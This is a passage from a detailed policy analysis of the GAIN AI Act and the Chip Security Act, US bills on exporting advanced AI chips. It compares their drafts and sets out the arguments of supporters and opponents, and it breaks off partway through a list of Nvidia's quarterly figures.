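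|---|---|---|---|
| Where the bill itself requires a license | All countries outside three BIS groups | Buyers tied to a country of concern | Buyers tied to a country of concern |
| Chips not designed or marketed for data centers | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| What an American buyer must do | Ask for chips on the offered terms | Ask for chips on the offered terms, then take "material steps" to buy within 15 business days | Ask for chips, then take "material steps" to buy within 15 business days |
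| Meaning of "backlog" | Undefined | Documented orders that the seller can't fill within standard lead times | Documented orders that the seller can't fill within standard lead times |
| How far ahead the seller must look | No limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Deadline for BIS rules | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |

#### Destinations and chips

Both later bills define a country of concern as one in BIS's country groups D:5 (countries under US arms embargoes) or E (state sponsors of terrorism and embargoed countries), plus Hong Kong and Macau. That makes about two dozen countries, according to *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), a Brookings commentary critical of the act. A country no longer counts merely because it hosts a Chinese or Russian base, and sellers can look up which countries are on the list.

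But the later bills would also require the certificate for sales to any buyer that has its headquarters in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent does, even if the chips are going elsewhere. They would require one for a sale to a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia, while SA 3714 would do so only if Malaysia itself counted as a country of concern. This is probably the clearest way in which Banks's text became stronger.

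The data-center limit mainly helps sellers of gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,280, more than double the first threshold in SA 3714. The later bills would exclude it if Nvidia neither designed nor marketed it for data centers, although BIS's existing license requirements would still apply. Calling a data-center chip a gaming card would not be enough to exempt it. Under the current export rules, BIS looks at technical characteristics as well as marketing, as Tom's Hardware reported from a BIS briefing.

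#### Requests that fall through

SA 3714 would let an American company block a sale to China by asking for chips it did not really want. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) (H.R. 5885) and the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) (S. 3150) would require the buyer to take material steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking. They would also require BIS to write rules on when a seller may go ahead because a request was late or not in good faith. In the earlier example, if the firm that wanted 2,000 chips never followed through, the seller could apply to send 6,000 to China instead of 4,000. This safeguard would add time, and the two periods together could take six weeks.

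The later definition of a backlog also limits which new requests count. A request for 6,000 chips would count only if the seller could not deliver them within a commercially standard time. An informal expression of interest would not count, because the buyer must have a purchase order, contract or similar document that specifies quantity, price and delivery time.

Brookings still finds the definition too vague. It argues that a cautious company might quote long delivery times while regulators might have a shorter "standard" in mind. This is a good objection, because neither bill sets a standard delivery time. Brookings also warns that officials will judge a company's forecast with hindsight, when a shortage that was hard to predict looks obvious. This objection is weaker, because both bills limit the forecast to what a seller could reasonably foresee from "material information" it already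 had, including what it told investors. A chipmaker surprised by a factory shutdown would have a defense, but one that had told shareholders it could not meet demand would have trouble signing.

S. 3150 gives BIS more guidance on comparable chips than the other versions do, referring to chips that use a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". This wording supports McGrail's reading and would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that H20s and Blackwells are unrelated. S. 3150 also broadens the forecast of future capacity to include such chips. H.R. 5885 covers comparable chips too, but does not direct BIS to consider how companies make them.

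#### Prices and the choice of buyer

The public notice requirement also changed. SA 3714 would make sellers disclose the price and quantity of each deal. Brookings argues that disclosing pending deals would push down the price of American chips and help foreign competitors in their own negotiations. S. 3150 largely addresses this by letting sellers withhold prices, customer names, contract terms and delivery schedules, though competitors would still learn that a sale was pending. Brookings also argues that a Chinese buyer has less reason to spend months negotiating a deal that it could lose to an American at the last minute, and that objection still applies to S. 3150.

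S. 3150 protects business secrets, so American buyers may have to decide whether to ask for chips without knowing what the Chinese buyer agreed to pay. Within those limits, BIS decides what sellers must disclose. H.R. 5885 has no such protection and entitles Americans to buy on the terms offered.

Neither later bill would let the government choose among American buyers. If Americans asked for 15,000 chips and the seller had only the 10,000 in the example, the seller would decide who got them. It could sell all 10,000 to its largest cloud customer and none to a university. SA 3714's opening statement names small businesses, startups and universities among the Americans it is meant to help, but GAIN would give them priority only over Chinese buyers, not over large American companies.

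S. 3150 also waives the certificate for chips that a company designs and makes exclusively for its own use. This could help cloud companies that develop their own AI processors but do not sell them.

### The exemption for trusted United States persons

H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 would also loosen export controls for some American companies. A "trusted United States person" would not need a license to send covered chips to a country that is not a country of concern, even if BIS's rules would otherwise require one. The company would have to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were running.

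BIS would set the standards for trusted status, but both bills fix a minimum:

- The company needs physical security, cybersecurity and other measures to prevent diversion.
- It may not install more than half of its total computing power, measured by TPP, outside the United States.
- Entities based in countries of concern, or doing most of their business there, may hold no more than 10% of its ultimate ownership.
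- It must go through an annual audit or attest that it meets the requirements.

S. 3150 adds a preference for chips and components from factories that help revive American semiconductor manufacturing. The bill does not specify how strong that preference must be.

Large American cloud companies that build data centers abroad would benefit most. They already have much of their computing power at home, so they could expand overseas without breaching the 50% limit, and they can afford the security and audits. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, supports the exemption and names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Japan and Singapore as places with the power supply to install American chips now. The benefit would be greatest in countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where existing rules require a license. Chipmakers would also gain, because their cloud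 customers could fill foreign data centers sooner.

The exemption would not help a Saudi company that wanted to own its chips, or an American startup that built most of its data centers abroad, however secure they were. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar effect. It arguably made foreign deployment easier for a few trusted American cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon), according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025).

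The exemption restricts who owns the chips but not, directly, who uses them. Export controls allow Chinese companies to rent American chips through the cloud, as McGuire notes, and neither bill changes that. A trusted company could put chips in Malaysia without a license and rent them to a Chinese AI developer, unless BIS required companies to limit such customers as a condition of trusted status.

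The two bills also waive different rules. Both cite section 744.23 of the export regulations, which covers supercomputers and other end uses. H.R. 5885 adds section 742.6, on regional stability, while S. 3150 adds section 742.4, on national security. BIS's license requirement for advanced AI chips appears to rest on section 742.6. If so, the Senate bill's exemption could leave in place the main requirement it is supposed to remove.

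## Who backs the bills, and why

The supporters of these bills often disagree about other AI policy. They include Republicans who see China as a military threat, Democrats who want to protect small companies, and groups that worry about losing control of advanced AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete for computing power, have backed the GAIN AI Act.

### China hawks: scarce chips and weak enforcement

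China hawks, who favor hard limits on China's access to American technology and capital, treat advanced AI chips as military inputs. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made their case at length to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) concedes that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend heavily, but says the country lacks computing power.

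Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith also cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that put US production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s (a Blackwell chip) and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, roughly 1% to 2% as much. If those estimates are right, foreign availability is low, and a Chinese company cut off from Nvidia can't simply buy the same computing power from Huawei.

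Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. They have some reason to overstate the problem, since they want the controls lifted. But Chinese buyers and brokers also go to great lengths to smuggle chips, which would make little sense if Huawei could supply what they wanted.

The military argument is less direct. Feith points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attacks deep inside Russia as signs of how AI will change war. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on China alleged that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, and that the Chinese military had since integrated DeepSeek into its systems. Nvidia replied that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", SpaceDaily reported. But the committee was worried that a commercial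 developer can use Nvidia chips to build a strong model that the military then uses. That could happen even if the Chinese military can fill its own data centers without American hardware, as it may well be able to.

Other versions of the argument are weaker. *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, correctly says that missiles and stealth aircraft depend on advanced microelectronics, but the bills mainly concern data center processors, few of which end up in missiles.

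Opponents often reply that export controls push China to make better chips of its own. Feith answers that Beijing would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. This is a fair point about Beijing's motives, but the controls could still speed up China's progress, for instance by guaranteeing Huawei the business of customers who would rather buy from Nvidia.

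Hawks back the Chip Security Act because they think smugglers are getting around the existing controls. FDD Action, in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), argues that BIS cannot keep up with the current scale of smuggling unless companies have the technology to detect it and a duty to report it. The day before the committee vote, the group also sent House members an *Action Alert* (2026) urging them to approve the bill.

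The act's lead sponsors, Cotton and Huizenga, made the case with examples. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), they listed several smuggling investigations:

- In Operation Gatekeeper, US authorities broke up a ring that bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers and stripped off the labels before trying to ship them to China.
- Singapore police raided more than 20 sites and charged three people with falsifying paperwork for chips that were officially going to Malaysia.
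- In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly built dummy servers, then used hair dryers to peel the labels off the real ones and stick them on the dummies to fool auditors.

The Super Micro case supports the sponsors' point that smuggling is a serious problem, but it also raises doubts about the version of the bill that the House committee approved six days after the letter. That version lets Commerce accept on-site audits as a chip security mechanism, and the defendants allegedly prepared for that kind of check. In the letter, Cotton and Huizenga asked for "technical anti-diversion solutions", which suggests they wanted more than inspections, though they also conceded that "no tool is foolproof".

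Moolenaar had made a similar argument in November 2025, on the day prosecutors announced another smuggling indictment. In a statement from the House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar* (2025), he said that China "will do whatever it must to catch up" and that the act was therefore "urgently needed".

Cotton and Huizenga present the Chip Security Act as a way to help exporters as well as a restriction. They write that better checks would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets". This matters to Republicans who want American chips in most of the world's data centers and do not want to block exports.

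Feith's testimony also shows that the Chip Security Act would leave much unaddressed. Chinese companies can rent chips through the cloud. For about a year after the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a gap in the rules apparently also let subsidiaries of Chinese companies in places like Malaysia and Singapore buy Blackwell servers lawfully. A location check would not have caught these sales, because the chips were where the buyers said they were. BIS announced on May 31, 2026 that such sales need a license. Feith accepts that no single bill is enough and wants Congress to pass several together, including the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with cloud rentals.

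### America First

GAIN appeals to the hawks for a different reason. Banks argued that it "puts America First by securing AI dominance at home" before companies send critical technology to adversaries. Cotton, the third-ranking Senate Republican, endorsed the act nine days after Banks and Warren filed their amendment. Senator Jim Banks's office (2025) republished the statement and the news of the endorsement from National Review, a conservative magazine, in *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders*.

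Banks is a China hawk, but GAIN allows sales to China when no American wants the chips. The administration had just reopened H20 sales, and a bill to ban them would have forced Republicans to oppose the president's decision outright. Banks could instead describe GAIN in Trump's own terms, as a law about serving Americans first. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund summed it up to Transformer as "America First, for AI".

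Several conservative organizations joined the later campaign for the Chip Security Act. American Compass, a think tank that favors a more active economic policy, signed a letter with Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation asking House leaders to keep the act in the 2027 defense bill. In the letter, they also supported the AI Overwatch Act, Representative Brian Mast's bill to temporarily bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern and let Congress review other sales. Heritage Action separately asked its supporters to contact their members of Congress about the bills.

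In May 2026, the Heritage Foundation, the think tank associated with Heritage Action, published *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary arguing that the United States does not know where its most important chips go. Dorsey called location checks based on signal delay one of the most promising solutions and noted that developers had already demonstrated them on Nvidia H100s.

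### Warren, Foster and distrust of Nvidia

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has presented GAIN mainly as a way to shorten the wait for chips. When the Senate passed its defense bill, which included GAIN, in October 2025, Warren said the provision would stop small businesses and startups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*. A long wait can ruin a startup, while a large company can often use chips it already has or rent them.

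GAIN would only partly solve that problem, since it would move a startup ahead of Alibaba but not ahead of Microsoft.

Warren's reasons for backing the Chip Security Act are closer to Cotton's. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*, Warren called the bill "a commonsense fix" that would help export officials stay ahead of smugglers. The statement does not mention startups or waiting times.

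Warren also objects to the sales themselves. In February 2026 she told reporters that selling the chips to China would do harm right away and be "worse in the long run", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban*. By then she was planning with Banks to "re-work" GAIN as a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act. The House version included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

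The dispute is partly about who makes these decisions. The White House sided with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the administration reversed its position on the H20 after he lobbied at Trump's Florida home, Mar-a-Lago. A lawmaker who thinks Nvidia has too much influence over the president has a reason to put limits in law, whatever the merits of any one sale. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that, according to lawmakers and advocates that November, Congress had become more likely to act after allegations that Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Huang resigned soon afterward. The allegation made Nvidia a much weaker opponent of the bills, though it has no bearing on whether location checks work.

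Foster, the Democratic co-lead of the House bill, has a more specific reason to discount industry objections. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had said in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America. The account comes only from Foster, who sponsors the bill, but it is more specific than anything Nvidia has said publicly about the act.

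Similar suspicions arose after the Super Micro indictment, when a group of senators called for a halt to Nvidia's GPU exports. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia has admitted it can estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's messages to its servers, and asked how the company could then fail to notice that chips were being diverted. One possible answer is that smuggled chips never contact those servers.

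### Americans for Responsible Innovation's campaign for GAIN

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI and other new technologies, campaigned for GAIN from the week after Banks and Warren filed it. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former undersecretary of the Army. On September 9, 2025, Carson and Oren Cass of American Compass wrote to ask Senate leaders to keep the amendment in the defense bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025), published the same day, described an escalating lobbying fight and quoted from the letter.

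Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in its 2025 letter that chips for China and chips for Americans compete for the same scarce inputs, even when they are different models. These inputs include high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. When chips are short, small buyers wait longest. ARI cited forecasts that packaging could remain a bottleneck through 2028, and noted that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell production about 12 months ahead.

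Nvidia had answered GAIN by denying that there was a chip shortage. ARI replied that if chips are plentiful, Nvidia has little to fear from the bill, because it can fill every American order and still sell to China, and that if they are scarce, its sales to China come at the expense of Americans. ARI also quoted Huang's remark to investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out". According to Transformer, Nvidia later said that Huang had been talking about cloud rentals, not chip sales.

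This argument is incomplete. Even with no shortage, a seller would have to go through the notice period, and a single unfilled order could still block the sale. GAIN would therefore burden Nvidia in any market, though much less when supply is ample.

The letter also overstates how narrow the amendment was by telling senators that GAIN placed "no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies. The right of first refusal applied only to countries of concern and countries under arms embargoes, but SA 3714 would also have written into law a license requirement for every country outside three BIS groups. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both American partners, are outside those groups.

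ARI's next letter had more signatures from former security officials, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security advisor, and Feith and Chris McGuire, who had both worked at the National Security Council. ARI released the letter the week Trump met Xi Jinping for trade talks that touched on chip sales. In ARI's announcement, *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, MacKenzie quoted Carson: "sell the chips to U.S. labs first".

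When the Senate passed its defense bill, ARI's MacKenzie also warned in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was developing the B30A, a Blackwell-based chip for China that would be more powerful than the H20 and the H100. The right of first refusal would have mattered more for the B30A than for the H20, because many Americans might want a B30A.

### Other AI safety groups

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on the risks of advanced AI, put more of its effort into the Chip Security Act. It published a case for the bill in September 2025, a reply to critics in December and a formal endorsement on March 2, 2026, according to the dates on its website.

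The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives public reasons much like the hawks'. It calls large-scale chip smuggling one of the most urgent gaps in national security and connects smuggled chips to Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. It describes location verification as a proven technology that needs no kill switches, backdoors or hardware changes. Its paper *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* compares selling advanced chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters.

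One of the group's examples is only partly relevant to the bill. The group cites an American company that pleaded guilty and paid $140 million because China's military had used the company's chip software in simulations of hypersonic missiles. The case shows that the Chinese military wants American technology, but the act covers chips and computers, and a location check on a processor would not stop anyone from misusing software.

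The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's reply to trade associations is better. The associations wanted companies to validate location verification "at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The group called this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. It would be reasonable to ask for a trial on, say, a few thousand exported servers, but if global validation must come first, the requirement can never take effect.

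At least two other groups have lobbied on the bills. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in January, lists GAIN and the Chip Security Act among the bills the group discussed with Congress in 2025. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed by Jeffrey H. Starr that July lists the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, and names "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among the client's concerns. It also lists federal funding for research on AI alignment and control, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage if they don't. Neither filing records whether the group supported the chip bills, though their other priorities make support likely.

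### Caution and verification

Any hawk could cite smuggling and national security as reasons to support the bills. People who fear losing control of AI might have further reasons.

A longer American lead could leave more room for caution. A developer two years ahead of its Chinese rivals could hold back a dangerous model for six months of testing and still be in front, but one only three months ahead would lose its lead. Neither ARI's September letter nor the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's endorsement makes this argument. The Action Fund says that it wants to maintain American leadership in AI and that people need to develop and deploy the technology safely, but it doesn't explain how the first would help the second.

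There is good reason to doubt that the bills would have this effect. American developers also race against each other, so a longer lead over China might not persuade any of them to slow down. GAIN might even speed them up by sending them chips that would otherwise have gone abroad. Carson argued for it partly on the grounds that more computing power would help American labs "develop the best AI". Someone worried mainly about the pace of AI development might therefore prefer the Chip Security Act, which makes smuggling harder without promising American labs more chips.

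Location checks could also help countries verify an agreement on AI. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so inspectors who know where the chips are would be more likely to find a large secret project. Rehman, the LessWrong critic of the March text, gives this as one reason for a mandatory record of chip locations.

The Chip Security Act would supply only a small part of the system needed to verify a treaty restraining American and Chinese AI developers. The act covers exported chips, but the treaty would require checks inside both countries, including on Huawei's chips, and some way to tell what the chips were doing. The act might still be useful practice, because companies and BIS would learn how often location checks fail and how people try to cheat them.

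### Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was the first of the three companies to take a public stand on chip exports in general, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supported export controls well before GAIN. But Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that none of the leading AI developers had published a formal statement on the bill. Chris MacKenzie of ARI said a developer that wants chips from Nvidia has reason to keep quiet, because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line".

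In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic backed the GAIN AI Act, Microsoft had publicly endorsed it, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Meta and Google had taken no position, according to a Reuters summary in Business Recorder.

In February 2026 Amodei went to the Capitol, where he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then Warren in private. Warren said they discussed AI safety and "the importance of keeping high-tech chips here in the U.S." Right after the meeting, she announced the new bill with Banks and promised to join Cotton's Chip Security Act. She had been promoting GAIN since September, so Amodei can't have converted her, although Axios presented her announcements as a boost from his visit. His meetings with Republicans may have mattered more, since they were the ones the White House was pressing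 in the other direction. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said afterward that Amodei and Huang disagreed about sales to China but shared the goal of American leadership.

Each company could gain from GAIN in its own way:

- Microsoft and Amazon would get a chance to buy chips before Chinese cloud companies did. If they qualified as trusted United States persons, they could also ship chips to their data centers in many countries without a license.
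- Amazon designs some of its own AI chips, so the waiver in S. 3150 for chips made for a company's own use could spare it some paperwork.
- Anthropic trains and runs its models on computing power that it gets largely from cloud companies, so it would benefit if they had more. It also competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which would have less.

The license exemption was probably the main attraction for the cloud companies. investingLive (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic all favored it. The original September amendment didn't include the exemption, but the stand-alone bills of October 31 and November 6 did. The Journal reported Microsoft's and Amazon's support a week after the second bill. This timing doesn't prove that the exemption won them over, but they are already among Nvidia's largest customers, so it's hard to see why they would badly need the right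 of first refusal.

The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that some government officials questioned whether the law was needed, since the Commerce Department already had the authority to enforce export controls. The department does have that authority, and Cotton and Huizenga relied on it when they asked Lutnick to start requiring technical safeguards before Congress acted. But only a law can address the supporters' complaint that the department has not used its power as they would like, or has used it and then reversed its decision, as with the H20.

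Six firms that specialize in tracking sensitive technology would also profit from the Chip Security Act, and in June 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders in support of it. They argued that reliable checks would bring "faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of them, GeoComply, already checks users' locations for companies such as the BBC and the betting firm FanDuel. These firms know the technology well, but they would be selling it to companies that the law had forced to buy it, so their assurance that the requirements are feasible deserves some skepticism.

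### Charges of self-interest

Opponents have questioned most of these supporters' motives. Nvidia told the House China committee that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". Its argument is that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which will then grow strong enough to compete elsewhere. Feith answers that chips are only one part of the industry. An American chip sold to a Chinese cloud company helps that company compete with Microsoft and Amazon, and may help a Chinese developer compete with Anthropic.

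Some critics on the right see AI safety groups as allies of the left. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* made that charge against Encode AI and another group over their lobbying for AI safety bills in Republican states. The article was about state laws, not chip exports. The charge would be wrong about the campaign for these two bills, because Banks and Cotton lead it with help from Heritage Action.

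According to Transformer, some people suspect Anthropic is willing to annoy Nvidia because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google. That could explain why Anthropic spoke up when others did not, but it isn't evidence that Amodei's reasons are insincere. In early 2026 he also urged lawmakers to adopt transparency rules for AI developers and higher taxes on very wealthy AI executives, neither of which would make Anthropic or its chief executive richer. Still, Anthropic stands to gain when Chinese rivals lack chips, even if Amodei is sincere.

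Supporters likewise accuse opponents of self-interest. MacKenzie told Transformer that self-interest alone explained Nvidia's opposition, and that people should take its claims "with a grain of salt" after its earlier denials of smuggling. The Action Fund points out that chip companies earn money on every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. It also quotes David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser and an opponent of GAIN, saying companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

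### Where the supporters' reasons differ

The coalition holds together because its members all want fewer advanced chips to reach China, at least while Americans are short of them. If the shortage ended, they would disagree. GAIN would then let Nvidia sell to China with little delay, and ARI accepted in its September letter that exports could proceed once Americans had the chips they needed. Feith would still object, because the concern in that testimony is how much computing power China has, whether or not Americans are waiting for chips.

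The AI Overwatch Act is meant to satisfy both groups. American Compass describes it as limiting sales of the most advanced chips and allowing sales of others only if they neither help an adversary's military nor reduce American supply. This may be why Warren and Banks could call it a reworking of GAIN even though it starts from a ban. Chip customers such as Microsoft and Amazon have less reason to care about a ban itself, and they would gain much less from a version without the license exemption.

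Supporters of the Chip Security Act differ over what the location checks are for. Cotton and the tracking companies hope the checks will lead to more exports. Foster wants to follow them with a requirement that advanced chips have a license to operate, which would give the government far more control over the industry than most Republican sponsors have asked for.

They also disagree about domestic AI regulation. Feith told senators that strict export controls were compatible with a "light-touch" approach to American AI companies, while Amodei wants Congress to pass transparency rules. After the February meeting, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, agreed with Amodei that if Congress overrides state AI laws, "there has to be something to follow it". Members who vote together on chips could easily split over a bill to override state laws.

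An agreement with China would divide the bills' backers further. Rehman wants chip records partly so that governments could one day verify a treaty on AI, while Feith and Banks want the United States to win the AI race with China. A treaty that limited both American and Chinese developers would give up some of the advantage the hawks want the bills to protect.

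## Why Nvidia, trade groups and the White House objected

Opponents of the two bills mostly said they accepted export controls in principle. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in December 2025 that he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). But Nvidia thought the GAIN AI Act would do nothing for Americans and would hurt its business abroad. The main complaint about the Chip Security Act was that foreign customers would not trust chips that Washington tracked.

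### Nvidia's answer to GAIN

In September 2025, Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act was trying to solve a "problem that does not exist" and would "restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips". It also said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. CSIS noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July that the United States had more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

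Banks took Nvidia's opposition as a bad sign. "You have to ask yourself, why would Nvidia be opposed to that?" he said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks ‘Very Suspicious’ Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*. If the company already put Americans first, a law requiring it to do so should not burden it.

A company can give American buyers priority and still be unable to sign GAIN's certificate. Chipmakers build many chips to order, so even such a company will usually have some unfilled American orders, and the September text left open whether those orders counted as a backlog.

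Nvidia's phrase "mainstream computing chips" also fit the September text fairly well, since that version covered powerful gaming cards and required a license to export covered chips to most of the world. The phrase was much less accurate for the stand-alone bills of October and November, which excluded gaming cards and applied the new requirements mainly to buyers tied to China and other countries of concern.

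### The comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia also compared GAIN to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, MeriTalk reported. In December, Huang called GAIN "even more detrimental to the United States", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

The comparison to the Diffusion Rule had some basis, because the September amendment would have required licenses for exports to much of the world. CSIS also saw a resemblance in GAIN's preference for American buyers, since it describes the Diffusion Rule as meant to keep at least half of chip companies' AI-related production for domestic users. But GAIN never included the Diffusion Rule's caps on each country's chip imports or its controls on model weights.

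By the time Huang spoke, the comparison was even weaker. The stand-alone bills would have left most countries' access to chips unchanged, or eased it through the exemption for trusted United States persons. It is hard to see how they could have harmed the country more than a rule that limited imports by most of the world.

For Nvidia's H20 sales in China, though, GAIN could have been harsher than the Diffusion Rule. The H20 fell just below the performance thresholds that BIS used when it wrote the rule, but GAIN's memory bandwidth test would have covered it.

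### What chipmakers called impossible

The most detailed objections came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' main trade group. Three days after Banks and Warren filed their amendment, its president, Neuffer (2025), wrote to the leaders of both chambers that companies would find it "virtually impossible" to make the required certification, and that BIS would therefore deny licenses for a wide range of commercial products.

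Neuffer also complained that the sponsors had skipped the usual committee review, which may help explain why the first draft had so many problems. The sponsors dealt with most of them in S. 3150, the stand-alone Senate bill of November 2025.

| Neuffer's objection in September | S. 3150 in November |
|---|---|
| Any American could halt a sale indefinitely just by signaling interest | The buyer must take material steps to buy within 15 business days |
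| Normal production time might count as a backlog | Only documented orders that the seller can't fill within standard lead times count |
| Sellers would have to publish confidential information about prices and customers | Sellers may withhold it |
| More than 140 additional countries would face restrictions | The bill's own license requirement applies to buyers tied to a country of concern |
| Chips for products like gaming consoles would need licenses | Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are excluded |
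| The law would freeze outdated performance thresholds | BIS may add parameters after 36 months, but the bill doesn't expressly let it raise or remove the existing limits |

Only the last complaint remains largely unanswered. The letter is good evidence against the September draft but weaker evidence against GAIN in general, because the sponsors have since changed most of the provisions it criticizes.

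In March 2026, Sen. Jim Banks said the Commerce Department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into its rules on H200 sales to China (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). If he is right, an administration that had fought the bill a few months earlier thought exporters could meet similar conditions. But Banks has an interest in describing the rules that way, since he wants Congress to write them into law.

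### David Sacks and the American tech stack

By late September 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Senate Republicans to drop GAIN. The law firm Akin reported in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) that the administration worried the bill would undermine its plan to flood global markets with American technology and conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China. In November, officials were also calling House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other lawmakers to ask them to oppose the bill, according to Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025).

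Sacks proposed a test for any export control: "does this help the American tech stack dominate the world?" A tech stack is the set of layers an AI product depends on, from chips and data centers to models and applications. These layers tend to be sold together, so a country that fills its data centers with Huawei's chips may also end up running Chinese models. CSIS quotes Sacks warning that in five years developing countries could be running on Huawei's computers and DeepSeek's models.

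According to Sacks, the Biden administration had assumed that China couldn't make enough chips to export any. If that were true, American companies would lose little by filling out forms, because their customers couldn't buy elsewhere. Sacks thought that China was catching up and that bureaucratic delays were now "a gift for Huawei", which could fill orders while American companies were held up.

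This is a strong argument against the Diffusion Rule and a fair one against GAIN's September text, under which a data center in Kenya or Brazil might have had to wait for a license. It is much weaker against the stand-alone bills, which would require a certificate for a sale to a Kenyan or Brazilian company only if its headquarters or ultimate parent were in a country of concern. They would also let trusted American cloud companies ship chips to most countries without a license, which would help spread the American stack.

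The argument also depends on how many chips Huawei can spare. The Institute for Progress estimated Huawei's 2026 production at 1% to 2% of American production. At that rate Huawei could barely supply its customers at home, let alone the developing world. But Sacks was talking about the next five years, and the estimate covers only 2026.

### Would lost sales pay for less research?

The market-share argument is that American chipmakers spend part of what they earn abroad on research, so if GAIN cost them sales in China, they would have less to spend on the next generation of chips. Huawei would gain those customers and their revenue, improve its own chips, and then compete with Nvidia in other countries.

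American chip companies made about three-quarters of their 2023 sales outside the United States, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), presented to the Senate Banking Committee on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). The council represents 80 technology companies, including chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers.

Some evidence also suggests that export controls hurt suppliers. *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found the affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in market value within 20 days of new controls. That figure reflects investors' expectations about future profits, not lost sales or research. But the article adds that suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment fell too.

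Nvidia's own accounts make it hard to believe that GAIN would have starved its research. In the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, Nvidia reported:

- revenue of $68.1 billion, up 73% from a year earlier;
- operating expenses, which include research, of $6.8 billion; and
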